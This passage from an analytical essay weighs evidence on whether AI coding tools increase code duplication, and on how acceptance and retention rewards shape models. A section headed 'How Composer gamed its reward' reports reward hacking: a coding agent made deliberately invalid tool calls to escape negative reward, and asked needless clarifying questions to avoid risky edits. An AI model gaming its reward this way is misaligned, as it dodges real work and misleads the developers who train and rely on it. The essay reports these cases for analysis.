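These trends cover all commits, whoever wrote them, and AI-assisted commits were only a quarter of the total in the 2026 study. Suppose that all commits were the same size and that people's own commits had not changed since 2023. For duplication to rise by 81% overall, the AI-assisted quarter would need more than four times the original amount:

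```
0.75 × 1  +  0.25 × 4.24  =  1.81
```

That is high but possible. The same calculation does not explain the 70% fall in moved code. Even if the AI-assisted commits had moved no lines, the total would have fallen by only 25%. To account for the whole fall alone, they would have to be about seven times as large as other commits. Otherwise, either GitClear is missing many AI-assisted commits or people working without AI have also moved less code.

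GitClear's reports don't form one continuous series either. In its article on the 2025 report, LeadDev wrote that blocks of five or more lines duplicating adjacent code had become eight times as frequent during 2024. In its own summary of that report, GitClear described four times as much cloning. A measure that had risen eightfold by the end of 2024 would have had to fall by more than three-quarters to be only 81% above its 2023 level in 2026. But Harding told LeadDev that duplication had kept rising, but more slowly, so GitClear must have changed what it counts or what it divides by.

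LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), the slides from a GitClear talk in October 2025, reports that duplication rose by 80% and refactoring fell by 50%. These numbers are closer to the latest figures. If the slides and the 2026 study use the same starting point, duplication had almost levelled off by October 2025, while developers kept moving less code.

Comparing developers who use AI heavily with those who don't would reduce the uncertainty about who wrote what, but the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the tools. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) examined 2,172 developer-weeks of data and argued that they do. The heaviest users wrote four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users and had nine times as much churn. Relative to lasting code, their churn ranged from slightly below to a little over twice that of non-users, so the ninefold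 figure is weak evidence of how carefully they worked.

### Projects before and after they adopt AI tools

Difference-in-differences compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change over the same months in similar projects that didn't. If duplicated lines rose from 10% to 12% of the code in the projects that adopted the tool and from 10% to 11% in the others, the tool's estimated effect is an increase of one percentage point.

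He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method on 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. They identified adopters by the project configuration files that control Cursor's behaviour. For each adopter, they looked for up to three projects in the same programming language with a similar age and recent pattern of activity, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. They measured all the projects monthly from January 2024 to August 2025.

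Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, did the same for coding agents, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. They separated 401 projects that showed no sign of an AI code editor from 117 that had used one before adopting an agent.

In both studies, the researchers ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for known problems, on each entire project. It counted warnings about possible faults, scored how hard the code was to follow, and measured duplicated-line density, the share of lines in textually duplicated blocks. The table gives the average change after adoption, with asterisks marking statistically significant results. The last row gives the approximate 95% range for density, calculated from the published standard errors.

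| Measure | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents, no AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6%* | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Warnings | +30.3%* | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Complexity | +41.6%* | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% | +7.9% | −0.9% |
| Range for density | −2% to +17% | −1% to +18% | −11% to +11% |

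The changes in density are relative. A rise of 7% takes a project from, say, 10% duplicated lines to 10.7%, not to 17%.

None of the three results for density is significant on its own, but their average, weighted by precision, is a rise of about 5%, with a range of roughly 0% to 11%. This is only a rough guide, because the studies may share some projects. It makes a small increase more likely than a decrease, and it excludes anything like a doubling of the share.

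Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the risk to quality comes from structural complexity rather than from copying and pasting. Complexity is the clearer problem in their results, but they overstate the contrast. Warnings and complexity are totals, which tend to rise as a project grows, whereas duplication density is a share. If a project doubled in size by adding more code of the same kind, its complexity would roughly double and its duplication density would stay the same.

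He et al. adjusted for project size in their main comparison. When they used another statistical model to separate Cursor's effect more thoroughly from that of project growth, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Much of the increase in warnings and complexity therefore seems to have come from the projects having more code.

The method also relies on the two groups having followed parallel trends before adoption. The Cursor projects and their matches passed a test of this on all five measures He and colleagues used. For agents, some of the differences in warnings and complexity appeared before adoption. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

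A configuration file shows only that somebody on the project tried Cursor. He et al. therefore repeated the analysis on projects where the people who edited those files had also made at least 80% of the commits, and on the months in which developers were still editing the files. Warnings and complexity rose more in these data than in the main sample, and duplicated-line density may also have risen modestly. This would be expected if Cursor increased duplication and the main sample understated the effect by including people who had stopped using it, but the evidence is weak.

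### New code and old code

The simplest explanation for the gap between an 81% rise and a 7% one is that GitClear measures duplication in the code developers are changing, while SonarQube measures it across the whole codebase. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicated, and developers add 10,000 more. At the old rate, 1,000 of the new lines would be duplicates. If the rate in new code rose by 81%, 1,810 would be duplicates, and the share of duplicated lines in the whole project would rise from 10% to 10.7%, an increase of about 7%.

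That is a relative rise of 7%, almost exactly what He and colleagues estimated, and too small for them to distinguish from chance. The match is partly luck, because half of the Cursor projects were less than a year and a half old and many probably grew by more than a tenth. If new code made up more than about a fifth of a typical project, an 81% rise in duplication within that code would have pushed overall density above the top of He and colleagues' range. The two results are consistent only if the projects grew fairly slowly or duplication in their new code rose less than GitClear found.

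Another reason is that difference-in-differences removes any change the two groups share. Developers in both groups could already have been using Copilot or ChatGPT, so He and colleagues measured the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already used, not the effect of using AI compared with using none. If those older tools had already doubled duplication everywhere, the comparison would show no effect, but GitClear's trend would show the doubling.

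They checked for this by looking for traces of other AI tools and found possible traces in 382 of the 806 projects. Most were a settings folder that developers also create when they don't use Copilot. The main effects were somewhat stronger in the remaining projects. But browser-based chat tools and much Copilot use leave no trace, so no comparison group can be guaranteed free of AI.

### Shares and totals

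The number of duplicated lines can rise even if duplication density stays the same. Suppose a project of 100,000 lines would normally grow by 10,000 over some period. With 76.6% more lines added, as in the projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, it would grow by 17,660 instead. If duplication stays at 10% of the code, the project ends with 11,766 duplicated lines instead of 11,000.

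For maintenance, the total amount of duplicated code matters at least as much as its share of the codebase. A developer who changes a rule such as the maximum discount has to find every copy of it. Adding unrelated code lowers the share of duplicated code but doesn't reduce that work.

This argument doesn't apply to all the projects. Those that already had an AI editor added about 6% fewer lines after agents arrived, so a steady density there means no extra duplication. The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as usual in the first month, but this increase had disappeared after two months, so any extra copies that came with it would have arrived in a single burst.

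### Copies that the detectors miss

The programs that count duplicates also use different thresholds. SonarQube usually requires ten identical statements in a row or 100 identical tokens, depending on the programming language, while GitClear requires five lines. The discount rule has twelve lines but only about 75 tokens, so an exact copy would count as a duplicate in GitClear and under SonarQube's statement threshold, but not under its token threshold. If models repeat many short pieces of logic and few long ones, GitClear will record a rise that SonarQube mostly misses.

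Both programs compare text, so they can also miss the Type 4 clones that a model creates when it reimplements an existing rule. Huang and colleagues used a method that can in principle find such clones, and agents' pull requests scored nearly twice as high for redundancy as people's, though only in one project.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 27.57% of the lines in human-written files were duplicates, a higher share than in AI-written files, mainly because of code repeated across files. But the AI-written files contained slightly more separate clones, at 0.504 per file compared with 0.448, so the two measures disagree about which group has more duplication. The result also depends on which human files the researchers chose for the comparison. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a high rate of duplication as a sign of AI authorship.

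### Fifty established projects

In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) examined 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, as they stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 had adopted coding agents by 2026. Unlike GitClear's latest study, this one starts before ChatGPT's release and around the time of Copilot's.

Marchezan and colleagues used models trained to recognise Type 4 clones to measure how similar functions were in purpose, and a separate score for how similar their text was. In Java, both kinds of similarity were significantly lower in 2024 and 2026 than in 2021, but neither changed significantly in Python. SonarQube's quality measures, which included duplicated lines, stayed largely stable. The significant changes the researchers highlight were improvements. By 2026, the projects had fewer code smells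 for their size and were estimated to need less repair work.

This is good evidence that AI tools don't inevitably fill a mature project with copies, but weaker evidence about how many copies they add. A project with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs. If agents added 50 functions that each repeated an existing one, only 50 or so pairs would be near-identical, and the average similarity would hardly change. There was also no comparison group of projects without agents, so we can't tell whether duplication would otherwise have fallen further.

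The projects' structural growth was generally slower between 2024 and 2026 than in the earlier period, particularly in the number of files, although Java developers made more commits and added more lines. For projects like these, there is little reason to think that a steady share of duplicated code hides a rising total.

A project that has survived for many years probably has maintainers who know the code and refuse needless additions, which may be why duplication didn't rise in the mature projects. The Cursor projects had a median of three contributors, and the private companies in GitClear's data may work differently from both groups. These results would make sense if AI tools added duplicates mainly where few people were checking for them, but none of these studies tested that.

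### Does the code cost more later?

Even a clear rise in duplication would matter only if it caused harm. He et al. estimate that projects add fewer lines of code in the months after warnings and complexity build up, which suggests that these problems slow development. They did not run the same test for duplication.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and from people for 90 days to measure how often developers reverted (undid) them. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot were between 10.5% and 12.5%, not significantly different from people. The agents differed more from one another than from people, so it is risky to generalise about AI-written code.

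Kraishan writes that "the feared debt has not materialized" on these measures within 90 days. But he didn't measure clones, and reverts are a poor sign of needless clones. Nobody has a reason to undo the copied discount rule until the shop changes its maximum discount, which may be long after the 90 days. Even then, someone would probably correct the number in the second copy rather than revert the pull request.

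The revert rates are also rough. Kraishan looked only at the file each pull request changed most and searched for later commits whose messages suggested a revert. This method misses code that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it could apparently count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex's low rate could partly reflect being given small, well-defined jobs.

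The human pull requests came from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. But only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from those projects, and the revert rate for Codex covers nearly all of its merged work, so the comparison is partly between different projects.

Another result makes agents look better than it should, because it depends on the size of the original pull request. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the original pull request, and the median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But the median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, and the median human one changed 52, so a single later commit would score 0.2 for the first and 1.9 for the second. The difference between Claude Code and people in the number of later commits was negligible.

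### Handing the code to somebody else

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how using an AI assistant affects the effort needed to change code later. The researchers recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then gave each solution to a different developer, chosen at random, who had to extend it without AI.

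The new developers took about as long whether or not the first developer had used an assistant. The quality of their finished code didn't differ significantly either, as measured by CodeHealth, a score that goes down for each of more than 25 kinds of structural problem. A further analysis didn't rule out a small benefit from AI, but its results were very uncertain. The developers who used assistants in the first round had finished about 31% faster, going by the median, and in this experiment, at least, that didn't make the work harder for the next developer.

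This addresses the original worry more directly than any count of duplicated lines, because it measures the work of a colleague who inherits the code. In the second round, assigning developers at random removes the problem that AI users differ from other people. The problem remains in the first round, where participants worked in the way they preferred, and those who liked AI may have been better or worse programmers. Borg and colleagues adjusted for participants' skill in Java.

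The experiment was a weak test of whether duplication slows developers down, though. Each solution added one feature to a fairly small program, and the next developer received it as a new task, so there was little chance for anyone to forget a copy. An assistant could have duplicated a rule without slowing anyone down, unless the second task happened to require changing that rule. Many participants also took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on participants' estimates of how long they had worked.

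Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth measure, but the company would arguably have gained more from finding that AI code needs monitoring. A bigger limitation is that the team ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. They also left the effects of excess code for future work. A developer who accepts a completion has at least had the surrounding file open, whereas an agent can add the refund module, the copied rule and the tests that confirm it while the developer works on something else. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with code written that way.

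## Is acceptance training the cause?

If duplication has risen where AI writes code, acceptance training is one of several possible causes. Each leads to a different prediction, and researchers have tested some of these predictions.

| Possible cause | How the refund module gets its own copy | What to expect if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance training | Developers approve copies more readily than calls, and training amplifies this | The same model copies more after the training than before |
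| Imitation | The model has learned from code full of copies, or repeats code in its prompt | Models copy before any reward, and more when the original is in front of them |
| Missing information | The model doesn't know that `order_discount` exists | Copying falls once the prompt mentions the function |
| Rewards for passing tests | The copy and the call pass the same tests | Models copy functions they know about, and their test scores don't suffer |
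| Cheap code | Twelve lines now take a second to write, so nobody looks for the function | Copying rises with every tool, however its maker trained it |
| Who adopts AI | Fast-growing teams write a lot of new code and adopt AI early | The gap between users and non-users shrinks when researchers compare similar developers |

Some evidence suggests that models duplicate code because they imitate their training data. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells in model-written code correlate highly with those in human-written code, and suggests that models pick them up from their training data. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the same tasks may lead both people and models to write badly structured code. Imitation also can't easily explain why a model would duplicate more than people do.

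### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first step. At each later step, a fresh session receives the existing program and a new requirement. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text, and later has to add support for other languages and for searching by code structure. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise it. The agent never sees the tests, and no developer approves the code.

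Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in complicated functions, where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a function:

```
mass of a function  =  complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion  =  mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
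```

They tested 15 models and compared the results with the histories of 473 open-source Python projects:

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The comparison between agents and people is rough. The 137 patterns came partly from wasteful code that agents wrote, which makes agents look worse. Also, each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a commit can be any size. The trend within the agents' own programs is better evidence. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs, and nearly all of the increase was duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

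One program by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. Its main function started at 38 lines and used a standard library to read the user's command-line options. By the eighth step it had 240 lines and read seven options by hand, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches. The agent never moved the repeated logic into a helper function (COPY instead of EXTRACT), even though it had written the code itself, was free to reorganise it, and had no reviewer to object to a large change.

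A reward for passing tests would have done little to discourage duplication, even if it had included tests of the next feature. Across the benchmark, the share of duplicated code at one step had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next step (−0.04) and only a weak correlation with the cost of that next step (0.11).

These results show that agents duplicate code when no developer is there to accept it, but the agents may still have been trained on code that developers accepted. Orlanski and colleagues don't report how the makers rewarded the models. One of the 15 models, Composer 2, belongs to a family that Cursor has trained partly on users' live responses. Its verbosity was 0.45 and its erosion 0.72, against medians of 0.44 and 0.72 for all 15. If those responses strongly favoured copying, we might expect Composer 2 to stand out. But it differs from the other models in many ways,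 and this version may have had little or no such training.

Rewards other than acceptance may also make code longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes two ways this could happen. Models trained on human preferences have earned higher rewards largely by giving longer answers, and a common algorithm for training on checkable results, such as tests, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Kadam notes that no one has directly studied how either effect changes code quality. Longer code isn't necessarily duplicated, but a bias towards length would favour a twelve-line copy over a one-line call to a shared function.

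Models can avoid some of the duplication when asked. Orlanski and colleagues reduced verbosity by roughly 30% in three OpenAI models with a prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid. In two of the three, quality still got worse from step to step, and the share of steps that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. But when Kadam tested quality instructions on shorter tasks, they increased the number of maintainability warnings on every model.

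### Knowing about a function and rewriting it

SlopCodeBench starts with an empty project, so it can't test whether an agent uses functions that other people have written. Ma and colleagues built RepoReuse to test this, with 75 series of five tasks set in five established Python libraries. They ran four models, each in two agent programs, for 3,000 task runs. Each task has a reference solution that calls certain existing functions, and the reuse rate is the share of those functions that the agent also calls. Some of these functions belong to the library, and the agent has to find them. The agent wrote the others in earlier tasks, and the prompt lists them by name with a description.

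Depending on the model and agent program, agents called 49% to 76% of the library functions and 67% to 86% of their own. They may have missed many of the library functions because they hadn't read them. On average, agents read 84% of the relevant ones in the first task but only 35% in the fifth. Lack of information can't explain why they missed functions of their own, because they opened the code of at least 98.9% of those, although reading a single line counted as opening it.

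In one series of tasks, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. The next task needed the same calculation, and the prompt listed the function. The agent read the function's code in full, then wrote the logic again. Its solution was 262 lines long, while the reference solution was 68, and it passed all ten tests.

By the fifth task, half of the series (50.8%) contained at least one rewritten function, up from 13.8% after the first. Ma and colleagues present this as duplication that deepens over time, but the measure is cumulative and can only rise. If each task had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding the first rewritten function, the share after five tasks would be:

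```
1 − (1 − 0.138)^5  =  52%
```

The agents therefore added duplicates at about the rate expected if nothing had changed. They called 83.9% of their own earlier functions in the second task and 69.1% in the fifth, which is better evidence of decline.

Ma and colleagues also varied what information the prompt contained about earlier work, using Qwen3.7-plus in the agent program OpenCode. They kept the earlier code in the project throughout.

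| What the prompt contained | Own functions reused | Series with a rewritten function by the fifth task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of functions with descriptions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| The full code of earlier work | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The list of functions more than doubled reuse, which supports the missing-information explanation. But the full code contained the same functions and didn't increase reuse at all. That fits imitation better, since a model can easily copy code that is in its prompt. The test is flawed because the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions and the full code did not, though all three prompts included a general instruction to reuse existing modules where sensible.

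Test pass rates hardly differed between the three conditions, as the explanation based on test rewards predicts. Across models, though, those that reused more also passed more tests. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash called 76% of the library functions and fully solved 72% of the tasks, while Qwen3.7-plus called 51% and solved 30%. Better models may be better at both reusing code and passing tests. The task design may also matter, because Ma and colleagues built the tasks around internal conventions that are hard to reproduce, so calling the existing function was often the safest way to get the right answer. A reward for passing tests could encourage reuse in such cases, but not for the discount rule, which any model can rewrite correctly.

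RepoReuse doesn't test extraction, because its instructions forbade agents to change existing files. Ma and colleagues also don't report how the models were rewarded, so the benchmark can show that other causes are enough to produce duplication, but it can't rule out that acceptance training adds to it.

### Who the heavy users are

In GitClear's January 2026 study, Harding compared heavy and light AI users on commercial teams working with Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code, with about 9 times the churn. Their lead in durable code probably reflects mostly differences between the developers themselves. Regular users' output was 4.2 times that of non-users, but only about 25% higher than their own in the same week a year earlier. Harding suggests that heavy users are more often senior engineers, who produce more anyway, and more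 often work at start-ups, where the median developer writes 89% more durable code than at large companies. Developers may also use AI most in weeks when they are already getting a lot done.

The 25% is only a rough estimate of what AI contributes. Many of these developers may already have been using AI a year earlier, which would make the estimate too low. The weeks chosen for their heavy AI use may also have been unusually busy, which would make it too high.

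Regular users copied and pasted 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, roughly in proportion to their higher output. This is a problem for any explanation that blames the tools, including acceptance training, because heavier use should then mean more copying per unit of work. Harding suggests that experienced developers remove duplicates before they commit the code, and he predicts that duplication will rise among less experienced developers as they use AI more. If he is right, differences in who uses the tools can hide an effect of the tools as well as exaggerate one.

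The study groups together tools whose makers train them differently. Harding lists a breakdown by provider as a question for future research. That breakdown would give better evidence about acceptance training, especially if it separated Cursor's Tab suggestions from its agent. But developers choose their tools, so the comparison would also need to account for who uses each one.

### What the timing can show

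In GitClear's data, copied lines became more common and moved lines less common between 2021 and 2025, a period when most assistants offered completions. Rewarding models for accepted suggestions was still unusual when Cursor described it in September 2025, so it probably didn't cause much of the early rise in copied lines, unless other companies were doing it without saying so. Choosing models by their acceptance rate, as GitHub probably did, is an older practice and could have contributed.

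Duplication kept rising as coding agents spread, although companies train agents mainly on simulated tasks. This suggests that acceptance rewards aren't necessary for the rise. They could still be a cause, because developers kept using inline suggestions alongside agents, and the earlier and later parts of the rise could have different causes. Code also became easier to produce throughout the period, so the timing fits at least as well with the explanation that people stop doing some of the work that prevents duplication when a tool can write the code for them. None of the experiments described here tests that explanation.

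The open-source projects in SlopCodeBench hardly changed over the same years. Orlanski and colleagues compared the 321 projects that had enough commits from before and after January 2024, and found a median change in verbosity of +0.002, against an average score of 0.19. Because the trend is strong in one set of projects and almost absent in another, it can't be matched closely to the dates when companies changed their training.

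### The missing experiment

The direct test is to train a copy of a model on acceptance, then give the original and the copy the same tasks in projects that already contain a suitable function to reuse. Training another copy for just as long on the same suggestions, but with acceptances and rejections assigned at random, would help separate the effect of acceptance from the effects of further training in general.

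In some tasks, `order_discount` should be in the prompt, and in others it should be elsewhere in the project, where an agent could find it by searching. A third group would have the rule only as twelve lines in the middle of the checkout code, so a model would have to extract it to reuse it. A few tasks should need two rules that look alike but ought to stay separate, to check that a model isn't sharing code indiscriminately. Researchers would count copies, calls and extractions. People who didn't know which version had written the code would also check a sample for rewritten rules that a clone detector had missed.

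| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The acceptance-trained version copies more than the other two | Training on acceptance favours copying |
| Both further-trained versions copy more than the original | Further training increases copying, whatever developers accepted |
| All three copy equally often | Any copying comes from earlier training or from the tasks |
| The acceptance-trained version copies less than the other two | Developers prefer reuse, and the training passes this on |

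The experiment would need many tasks but no new technology. If the original model copied code in 40% of cases, researchers would need about 1,500 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. With 375 tasks, the number each combination of model and agent program completed in RepoReuse, they could reliably detect only a rise of about ten percentage points.

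A laboratory test can't show what happens once developers edit the code, so it should be paired with an experiment in a real product. A company could randomly assign whole teams to the model from before or after acceptance training, then count the clones in their new code six and twelve months later. It should assign teams rather than individuals because colleagues share a codebase and remove one another's duplicates. Both models would have to stay fixed throughout, which would be a major change for a product like Cursor Tab that retrains its model several times a day. The company should measure both total clones and clones per thousand new lines, and record how often somebody changed one copy and forgot the other.

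The editor would have to stay the same too. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's teams kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, and dismissals fell by 22%.

There appears to be no public version of either experiment. Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compares a version of Gemini before and after it was fine-tuned for the company's own engineering work. Developers accepted about 4.5% more of the code from the fine-tuned model than from the original. But that training was meant to specialise the model, and the comparison measured how much code developers accepted, submitted and kept, not whether it duplicated existing functions.

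Microsoft's tests of the Copilot model are the closest in other respects. The company assigned users at random and compared candidate models with the existing product, usually for one or two weeks. It measured how many accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes, but it didn't count clones. In one round, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, and only further testing revealed that these models duplicated code and had other faults. The duplicates were mostly repeated lines next to the cursor, not copies of code from other modules.

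## Does rewarding code that survives solve the problem?

GitHub and Cursor now also measure retention, meaning whether accepted code is still there some time later. This improves on acceptance alone because a model no longer gets credit for code that the developer soon deletes. It does much less to reduce duplication, because the copied discount rule causes harm by staying in the program.

### What companies measure now

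When GitHub stopped relying on the acceptance rate alone, it added a count of the characters developers accept and keep. If a developer accepts a 400-character suggestion and then deletes 300 characters, the suggestion still counts as accepted, but the new measure counts only the 100 characters that remain.

GitHub reported a 20% improvement for its 2025 model, but the acceptance rate also rose by 12%. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the code (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07). Slightly longer suggestions could account for that, so the improvement doesn't show that developers deleted less of what they accepted.

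Similar measures exist for agents. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. It uses this rate to compare versions of its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists an "edit survival" measure for Copilot that compares short, overlapping stretches of text.

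Cursor also trains its agent model, Composer, on live responses from users. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a training cycle similar to Tab's, in which each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Cursor benchmarks each new version and releases it if it isn't noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

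Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. They also don't say whether persistence is part of the reward or only a check on the result. If persistence is only a check, it affects which versions Cursor releases but not how each training update changes the model.

Rewarding retention avoids crediting code that the developer soon removes. Suppose a developer accepts the twelve copied lines, remembers a minute later that `order_discount` exists, and replaces the copy with a call. An acceptance reward would still credit the copy, but a retention reward would not. Such corrections could be a useful source of training data, since developers in one of the studies described earlier abandoned 31% of accepted completions within fifteen minutes.

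Waiting for days before rewarding code would catch more removals. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that when developers removed a function or class, they did so after a median of 3 days if an agent had added it and 34 days if a person had. These medians cover only code that was removed, so they don't show how long agents' code lasts in general.

### Counting by the character

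A measure that counts characters can favour copying even more than acceptance does. The expected score of a suggestion is:

```
chance of acceptance × number of characters × share of characters kept
```

The copied rule takes about 400 characters, the call about 30, and the extraction about 450. The table is based on the same assumed chances of acceptance as before and on the assumption that developers keep everything they accept.

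| Option | Characters | Assumed chance of acceptance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 400 | 0.60 | 240 |
| CALL | 30 | 0.70 | 21 |
| EXTRACT | 450 | 0.30 | 135 |

COPY now scores highest whether or not the shared function exists. With these same chances, CALL scored higher than COPY under Cursor's simplified reward, which ignores length. Here COPY scores more than eleven times as much as CALL. CALL would score higher only if developers deleted more than 91% of the copied code they accept.

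This is an inference about what the measure would favour if a company used it alone. GitHub also looks at the acceptance rate, how often Copilot shows a suggestion, speed and other results from live trials. The training rewards it has described don't include retained characters, so the measure probably affects the model mainly through GitHub's choice of which version to release. The acceptance rate favours short suggestions and retained characters favour long ones, so using both should prevent extremes in either direction. But neither measures whether the shop already has the rule.

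Cursor's Keep Rate avoids the bias towards length because it measures the share of code that developers keep. But it gives the copy and the call the same score, 100%, if developers keep both.

### Bad code that stays and good code that changes

Retention works as a measure of quality if people remove bad code and leave good code alone, but they often leave duplicated code alone too. Nobody removes the copy in the refund module until they know it is there, and clones in human-written programs have often lasted through many releases.

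Good code, meanwhile, changes when the business does. Suppose that an assistant at one shop copied the discount rule into the refund module, while an assistant at another extracted it into a shared function, `order_discount`. Six months later, both shops raise the maximum discount from 40 to 60. At the shop with the shared function, a colleague edits the two lines that contain the maximum. Refunds stay correct, and 10 of the function's 12 original lines survive. At the shop with the copy, a colleague updates only the checkout, so all 12 copied lines survive but refunds still use the old maximum.

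A longer wait therefore doesn't necessarily improve the measure. When the copy starts to cost money, it has a better retention score than the shared function. If someone later corrects the mistake by changing the two lines in the copy, the scores become equal. The copy scores worse only if that person replaces it with a call to the shared function.

In practice, Cursor's feedback comes far too early for any of this. Jackson and colleagues write that most interactions are short, so Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to take on longer tasks, and users to return every few hours or less often to judge the finished work. Their feedback should then better show whether the refund module does its job, but the shop is still unlikely to change its discount rule before they give it.

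### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer has already learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, an agent has to make a tool call, a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no negative reward.

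Discarding examples from the training data affects what a model learns. Cursor's training gave failed attempts at hard tasks negative rewards, which made such attempts less likely. Broken calls were discarded, so training did not discourage them, and the model could make them instead of attempting the hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The other trick was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A question about whether refunds should include the first-purchase bonus could prevent a mistake. But Composer wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, and a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely it edited anything. Cursor saw in its monitoring that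 Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stop the decline. It hasn't published the new formula.

Both tricks raise expected reward in the same way as Cursor Tab's silence, but Cursor wanted Composer to attempt difficult work. This matters for EXTRACT because a model that has learned to avoid risky edits may leave the checkout code alone even when moving the rule would be best for the project.

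### Would users notice the copy?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

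This argument is reasonable for the two tricks they describe. A user who asks for a refund module and gets a broken command or an unnecessary question still doesn't have the module. But Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, not through user complaints.

The argument is much weaker for duplicated code. A user who receives the copied rule has a refund module that works. They keep the edit and don't send a dissatisfied message, so both outcomes Cursor reported look good. If a colleague traces a wrong refund to the copy months later and complains to the agent, the complaint will count against the agent's work that day rather than the edit that made the copy.

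Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward captures what users want. Even that reward would not account for what a colleague who inherits the duplicated code needs.

Users may also be checking less. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in one month in 2026. Some of that code may still go through review in a pull request. But if nobody reads an edit before committing it, its survival an hour later is evidence only that it hasn't caused an obvious problem.

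Even mistakes that crash a program can go unnoticed for much longer than an hour. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's librealsense project but never defined the constant. A maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. In the Firecrawl project, Devin passed an argument that didn't exist, and the bug lasted 42 days.

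Problems in AI-written code persist in many projects. Liu and colleagues ran code-checking programs before and after each of about 300,000 AI-written commits in more than 6,000 projects, then checked whether the problems those commits introduced were still in the latest version of each project. Of 464,900 problems, 22.7% remained. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, for those more than nine months old. Most of the problems were minor, such as unused variables, and the study did not compare AI-written code with human-written code. But standard tools can detect each of these problems automatically. A second copy of a business rule is usually harder to find, so there is little reason to expect people to remove it faster.

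### How long does AI-written code last?

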